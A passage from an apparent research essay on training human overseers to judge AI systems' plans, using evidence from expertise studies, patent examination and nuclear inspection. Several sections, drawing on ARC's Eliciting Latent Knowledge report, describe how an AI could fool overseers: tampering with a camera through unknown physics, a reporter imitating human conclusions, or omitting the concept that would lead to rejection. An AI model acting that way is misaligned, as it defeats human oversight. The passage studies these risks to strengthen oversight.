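| Lumbar puncture | Years of practice without correction | The course and the test used the same checklist |
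| ECGs | Waiting for patients with each disorder | The test used mostly clear examples and left out irregular rhythms |
| Chick sexing | Working out what to look for | The test used 18 photographs instead of live chicks |

Counting hours of practice as well as calendar months is one way to tell these apart. If people finish sooner with the same amount of practice, the course has removed idle time. If they reach the same standard with less practice, the teaching has become more efficient. If the standard or the test has changed, neither figure shows much. By this measure, SHERLOCK removed idle time, since its trainees practised for about twice as long as technicians normally would in four years. The lumbar puncture course may have made practice more efficient, but to confirm this the researchers would need to know how many hours the neurology residents had spent on the procedure.

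Hoffman and colleagues expect most of the time savings to come between apprentice and journeyman, and progress from journeyman to expert to remain slow. They illustrate this with a sketch rather than data, but it fits the results for the Digital Tutor's graduates, who outperformed working technicians on most tests but did not overtake senior specialists.

### Which explanations the cases cannot separate

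The fast cases usually have several advantages at once. The ECG students had few things to learn, a good background, tracings that experts had already labelled, and immediate feedback. Any of these could account for much of their progress, and the study did not test the module with any one of them removed.

Prior knowledge and the amount to learn are especially hard to separate, because people who know more about a subject have less left to learn. FSI's figures can't show how much of the extra time for Arabic comes from having more to learn and how much comes from learning each item more slowly.

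It is also hard to separate the effect of a good teacher from that of a regular environment. If nobody can explain how to make a judgement, the experts may be relying on clues they can't describe, as the nurses were, or there may be no reliable clues. Interviewing experts can reveal the clues in the first case but won't help in the second.

An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign medical students to learn to read ECGs from written rules, from tracings with feedback, or from both, for the same number of hours. They could measure the students' knowledge beforehand and test them six months later on tracings from a different hospital.

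## What the evidence implies for teaching people to judge AI plans

Overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system's plan should go ahead, would learn under worse conditions than most of the people described so far. A technician who replaces a faulty circuit card soon finds out whether the machine works. An overseer may approve a plan whose effects take years to appear, or refuse one and never learn whether it would have worked. If the plan rests on an idea that only the AI system has worked out, no human teacher can explain it or mark the overseer's answers.

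Nuclear inspectors and patent examiners do the work most similar to judging AI plans today. They check technical plans that other people have written, and they often don't find out whether their judgments were right.

### Judging a plan instead of making one

Most of the courses trained people to do something, such as repair a network or find a chess move. An overseer only has to decide whether somebody else's answer is good enough, which should often be easier. The grandmasters could explain AlphaZero's solutions but found fewer than half of its moves in the puzzles that followed. Similarly, someone who cannot design a bridge might still check that its engineers had allowed for wind.

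A judge also has to notice what a plan leaves out. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. An attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera.

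If the observer picks three weaknesses at random, the chance of checking the right one is 3%. Yet the observer would have understood the trick if someone had explained it. The same thing happened when people who had learned about contingent contracts failed to think of them during a negotiation. So besides learning a concept, overseers need either practice in noticing when it applies or a list of things to check and the time to go through it.

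People asked to oversee a machine also tend to start doing its work. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Checking this way is thorough but saves no time, and it's impossible when the overseer could not have written the plan.

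Some participants proposed a better approach: learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses and checking only the tests that mattered most. They wanted to check tests with zero or full marks and tests with unusual answers, because they expected more mistakes there. They also wanted to check tests where a student would fail if the AI gave too few points. They already knew how to grade, though, which presumably helped them guess where the AI would go wrong. An overseer in an unfamiliar field would have to learn both the subject and the AI's typical mistakes.

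The US patent office has its reviewers ask whether an examiner's decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one (Evans and Spyrou, 2025, *Ensuring reliable and durable patents*). Overseers could use the same rule to approve a plan they could not produce themselves, but they would still need to know enough to recognise an unreasonable one.

### Practice when outcomes come late or never

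People develop sound judgement when they get quick, clear feedback, and an overseer's job may provide very little of it. If most plans are good, overseers also get few chances to practise on bad ones.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 plans are sound, and that an overseer judges both sound and flawed plans correctly 80% of the time. The overseer will refuse four of the five flawed plans, but also 19 of the 95 sound ones. Most of the refusals will be mistakes, and colleagues may press the overseer to approve more. Someone who approved every plan would be more accurate overall, at 95%, but would miss all five flawed plans. A course for overseers should therefore report how many flawed plans they miss and how many sound plans they refuse, rather than their overall accuracy.

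Patent examination shows how hard it is to learn from late outcomes. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid. But few patents reach court, and those that do may not be typical, so examiners can learn little about most of their work from court decisions.

Examiners depend instead on feedback from supervisors, and GAO found that supervisors' reviews probably overstate the quality of the work. Supervisors do not have to choose the work at random, and they can leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. An examiner can pass even if every piece of work the supervisor reviewed contained an error. In focus groups, examiners told GAO that they put the number of applications they process ahead of quality. A learner in such a system could easily become faster without becoming more accurate.

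An organisation could give overseers better feedback by having them practise on plans with known flaws. ARC's report describes one way to produce such cases, in which a trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then reveals what really happened. The report suggests using these cases as a source of correct answers for training an AI system, but they could also train people. Like SHERLOCK's problems, they would show learners in a few weeks failures they might otherwise wait years to see.

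People can only plant flaws they understand themselves. This method could therefore make overseers much better at applying concepts that somebody already has, but it couldn't teach them a concept that only the AI system has.

### How long inspectors and patent examiners train

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives inspectors up to 24 months to qualify. After basic training, they can do limited work under close supervision. Before they can inspect independently, a board of at least three people questions them for about two hours.

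The 24 months is a deadline, so many inspectors may finish sooner. Resident inspectors, who work at a particular plant, can follow a newer programme with three phases. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) gives expected lengths of a few weeks for the first phase and several months for the second, but no length for the third, an apprenticeship.

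Some specialists take longer to qualify. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) cites an earlier finding about the inspectors who check that plants can account for their nuclear material. These inspectors can take more than two years to qualify, and the agency had few of them and no plan for quickly qualifying more if it needed to.

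New American patent examiners start in a training academy. Evans and Spyrou say the patent office is moving towards an eight-week, 320-hour programme. Examiners then work under supervision and take up to 135 more hours of courses. To sign their own decisions, they must complete a further programme of about 18 months, which includes a close review of at least 34 of their decisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the office evaluates their work in two separate periods before giving them permanent authority. Until then, a more senior examiner has to sign everything they produce.

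The academy and the signing programme together take about 20 months. Examiners probably have to gain experience before they enter the signing programme, so the full time from hiring to independence is probably longer.

| Who checks the plans | Training before they decide alone | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor inspectors | Up to 24 months | A board questions them |
| US inspectors of nuclear material accounts | Can exceed two years | A board usually questions them |
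| US patent examiners | Eight weeks of classes, supervised work, then about 18 months in the signing programme | They can sign their own decisions |
| European patent examiners | Two years | They still decide in groups of three |
| UK patent examiners | Two to five years | They can apply for promotion |

The European figures come from the European Patent Office (EPO), which makes three experts responsible for each decision. The British figure comes from *Career Progression*, a page on the recruitment site Gradcracker. It is for promotion to a grade that requires examiners to be independently proficient, so it is only a rough guide to when they could first work alone.

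Training typically takes about two years, but most of that time is supervised work. The American patent courses total at most 455 hours, or about 11 forty-hour weeks. The EPO gives new examiners around 55 days of classroom training, which is also about 11 working weeks. Both offices evidently believe that classes alone don't prepare people to judge new cases, as the research on tutoring would suggest.

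These times don't include years of earlier education. The EPO requires at least a master's degree in the examiner's technical area, and American examiners are also engineers, scientists and other technical professionals. But patent examiners have to learn a great deal of law, and inspectors have to learn to deal with plant staff and members of the public. An overseer might need much less of this.

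Official training times, like the ten-year rule, don't show how quickly people could learn. The resident inspectors' programme comes closest to letting learners set the pace. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), trainees ask for an assessment when they think they can do a task alone. A mentor watches them and records either "met standards" or "not ready yet". This resembles mastery learning, but it depends heavily on experienced mentors, and nobody could mentor an overseer in a concept that no person has.

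### Separating judgement from technical knowledge

The NRC requires plant inspectors to have more than technical knowledge. Technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors can help with an inspection, but must work under a fully qualified inspector. The NRC's qualification boards ask a limited number of technical questions and mainly use scenarios to test whether candidates can turn what they know into the right action. Resident inspectors receive their scenarios 30 to 45 days before the final assessment, which gives them time to gather information and prepare a response.

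An organisation that uses advanced AI systems could likewise spend a year or two training a small group of overseers to question plans, check evidence and notice gaps, and then teach them the extra concepts that a particular plan requires. Each new plan would then need only hours or weeks of further training.

But experience may carry over less than this suggests. When a qualified inspector moves to a different kind of inspection, the NRC allows two years to meet the new requirements, although the inspector gets credit for earlier training and does not face another board. An overseer who is good at judging plans for software might similarly need months to learn to judge plans for a biology laboratory.

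The judging itself also takes time. In an example from GAO, the patent office allows an examiner 16.6 hours for an application about fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one about satellite communication. A junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for the fishing lure application, more than double what the most senior examiners get. An organisation that gave an overseer an hour to learn a concept and judge a complex plan would be expecting much faster work than patent offices do.

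Overseers would need refresher training too, especially in concepts they rarely use. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency tracks such training informally and that many staff rely on personal reminders to complete it.

### Judging with help from AI

An AI assistant could reduce how much an overseer has to learn, but people may simply accept its opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants for people checking whether AI-written answers were factually correct. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

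The researchers, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, also combined human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. This method is useful when an AI's confidence is a good sign of whether it is right, but it would be dangerous with a system that might be trying to get a bad plan approved.

Fact-checking is also much easier than judging an expert's plan. A person who finds a reliable source can usually tell whether it supports a claim about, say, the date of a battle, but an overseer may not know what evidence about an unfamiliar chemical process implies. Jain and colleagues' results therefore suggest how to design an assistant, but they don't show that non-experts with an assistant could judge expert-level questions.

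*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of a similar problem, in which people judged answers with access to an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving these people meaningful help is "non-trivial". Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is an obvious danger for an overseer who reads a confident, well-written plan before thinking about the problem.

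As a precaution, overseers could write down what they expect a good plan to include before they see the AI's version, much as the better language-model tutors made learners answer first. Another precaution would be to teach the concept with cases unrelated to the plan. A better test than either study would be to teach non-experts for a few hours, ask them to judge experts' answers, some of them wrong, and compare their decisions with those of experienced practitioners. It should include a group with an assistant but no teaching, because the assistant might account for most of the taught group's accuracy.

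### A rough estimate of the hours

The research on tutoring software allows a rough estimate of how long such teaching might take. A typical student there needed about seven opportunities to practise each knowledge component. Suppose each opportunity takes an overseer ten minutes, because a realistic case takes longer to read than a step in algebra:

Hours = components × 7 rounds × 10 minutes ÷ 60

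| Components to learn | Hours of practice | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | A day and a half |
| 100 | 117 | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1,167 | 29 weeks |
| 10,000 | 11,667 | 5.6 years |

The Digital Tutor course lasted roughly 640 hours, enough time to learn about 550 components at 70 minutes each. That number is plausible for a course in running a ship's networks, since an early programming tutor was built around several hundred rules. But this is a weak check on the 70-minute figure, because nobody seems to have published a count of how many components the recruits learned.

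Ten minutes per knowledge component is also plausible for the Digital Tutor. Its harder problems took 30 to 40 minutes, but diagnosing a single network fault could require several components. If a 35-minute problem used three or four, the recruit spent about ten minutes on each.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The next table starts from the 1,000-component subject and changes one assumption at a time. The low figure for rounds is for learners who start with 75% of steps right and need to reach 80%, and the high figure is for learners who start at 65% and need to reach 99%.

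| Assumption | Low value | High value | Resulting hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 100 | 10,000 | 117 to 11,667 |
| Minutes per round | 1 | 35 | 117 to 4,083 |
| Rounds per component | 3 | 40 | 500 to 6,667 |

The number of components affects training time the most, and it is also the hardest factor to know in advance, particularly for a subject that no one has taught before. An organisation would therefore learn more about how long training will take by working out which concepts a plan depends on than by trying to make each practice round slightly faster.

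Seven rounds typically bring a learner to about 80% accuracy, which is too low if a decision depends on many concepts. If a plan depends on ten concepts and the overseer applies each one correctly 80% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11% (0.8^10). At 95% accuracy per concept, the chance is about 60%, and at 99% it is about 90%.

These chances are probably too pessimistic, because mistakes tend to occur together and some won't change the decision. But the same effect appears on a smaller scale in patents. According to GAO, 92% to 98% of patents met each of the four legal requirements in fiscal year 2023, while only 84% met all four.

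If each concept needed 40 rounds to reach 99%, the ten-concept plan would require about 67 hours of practice, not 12. That is still less than two weeks, but the estimate leaves out the time an overseer needs for initial explanations, missing background knowledge and later refreshers. It also leaves out the work of finding the concepts and preparing the cases, which can cost a great deal, as it did for the Digital Tutor.

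METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of task these systems could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months on a similar measure. At either rate, AI systems could be completing tasks about twice as long by the end of a 16-week course as at the start.

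### Could human understanding keep up?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a reason to doubt that teaching would be enough. In its example, an AI system for a vault that holds a diamond predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. A thief might have replaced the diamond or tampered with the camera, so the owner wants to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. To do this, the owner trains a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, on cases where people know the right answer.

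The reporter could learn either to report the information the AI system has or to predict what a person would conclude from the same evidence. Both score perfectly in training as long as people judge the training cases correctly. They give different answers only when the system has information that people lack. For example, the system might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person has discovered. A reporter that had learned to imitate people would then report that the diamond was safe.

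The report considers using AI systems to improve people's understanding by helping them make observations, propose hypotheses and run experiments, which it calls "doing science". Better-informed people could then set and answer harder training questions, including some that would expose a reporter that imitated less knowledgeable people.

ARC objects that acquiring knowledge by training a model may take less computing than acquiring it through science. AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to make its predictions more accurate. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas people extend their knowledge through changes that make sense to them. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computing to reach the same knowledge.

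The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost much more to train. If so, a developer who insisted on understanding everything would have to spend far more than a competitor who only wanted good predictions. ARC wanted a method that would add little to the cost of training.

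The report also considers a more direct method, searching for the change in people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. But the most accurate set of concepts might not include familiar ones such as "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict what the camera would show without being able to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

ARC does not claim that any of this will happen. It rejects a proposal as soon as someone can describe a plausible case in which the proposal fails, because ARC wants a solution that would work for AI systems far more capable than today's. A proposal could fail this test and still be useful for many years.

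The report also acknowledges that people might understand a finished model much faster than they could have discovered its contents. In its example, aliens hand us the computer code that simulates our universe. Finding the rules ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to what we know might take "a mere few years". ARC was not satisfied with this possibility because it wanted to explain how people would know they had found the right match.

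### Whether a few concepts are enough

One reply is that an overseer does not need to understand everything the AI system knows. To reject the plan for the vault, the owner may need to learn only that a certain pattern of signals corrupts the camera's memory and that the plan produces this pattern, rather than a complete theory of transistors. An AI tutor could supply as many examples as the owner needed and answer questions. By the estimate above, learning ten concepts takes 12 hours at the ordinary standard, while learning 10,000 takes more than five years.

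As with chick sexing, people can learn an idea from a short lesson much faster than it was discovered, so the time and effort behind a scientific discovery are a poor guide to how much is needed to teach it. The AlphaZero study also suggests that people can learn a little from a machine even when nobody can state the concept.

But the reply works only if someone can identify the right few concepts. The observer in ARC's example missed the trick after checking three of the camera's 100 weaknesses, and an excellent lesson on those three would not have helped. If the AI system that wrote the plan also chooses what the overseer learns, it could leave out the one concept that would lead the overseer to reject the plan. It might do this without intending to deceive, because it misjudged what mattered.

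A second AI system could look for what the first had left out, but it would need to be both capable and honest, which is also uncertain. ARC's report warns that there may be no safe way to train honest assistants. It assumes for the sake of argument that developers can do so, so its objection applies even if the assistants are honest.

The reply also depends on overseers having the background to learn each concept quickly, as the grandmasters and medical students did. If a plan depended on ten concepts in a field the overseer had never studied, the overseer might have to learn hundreds of components.

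ARC's objection assumes that some important plans depend on knowledge that would cost more to teach than developers are willing to pay. If developers would accept twice the cost, or if a law required every competitor to pay it, teaching could remain practical even when it was much less efficient than training a model. The objection also matters less if the AI can usually offer another plan that works nearly as well and uses only ideas people already understand.

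Finally, an overseer can refuse a plan until someone explains it. An American patent examiner who rejects an application has to show why the invention does not qualify. With AI plans, an organisation could instead put the burden on the proposer, and approve a plan only after the overseer had learned its main concepts and applied them correctly to new cases. This would protect against overseers approving plans they didn't understand, but it wouldn't help if nobody had thought to teach a concept they needed. It would also delay or block some good plans. That might matter little for a new office computer system, but a great deal for a medical treatment that patients needed within weeks.
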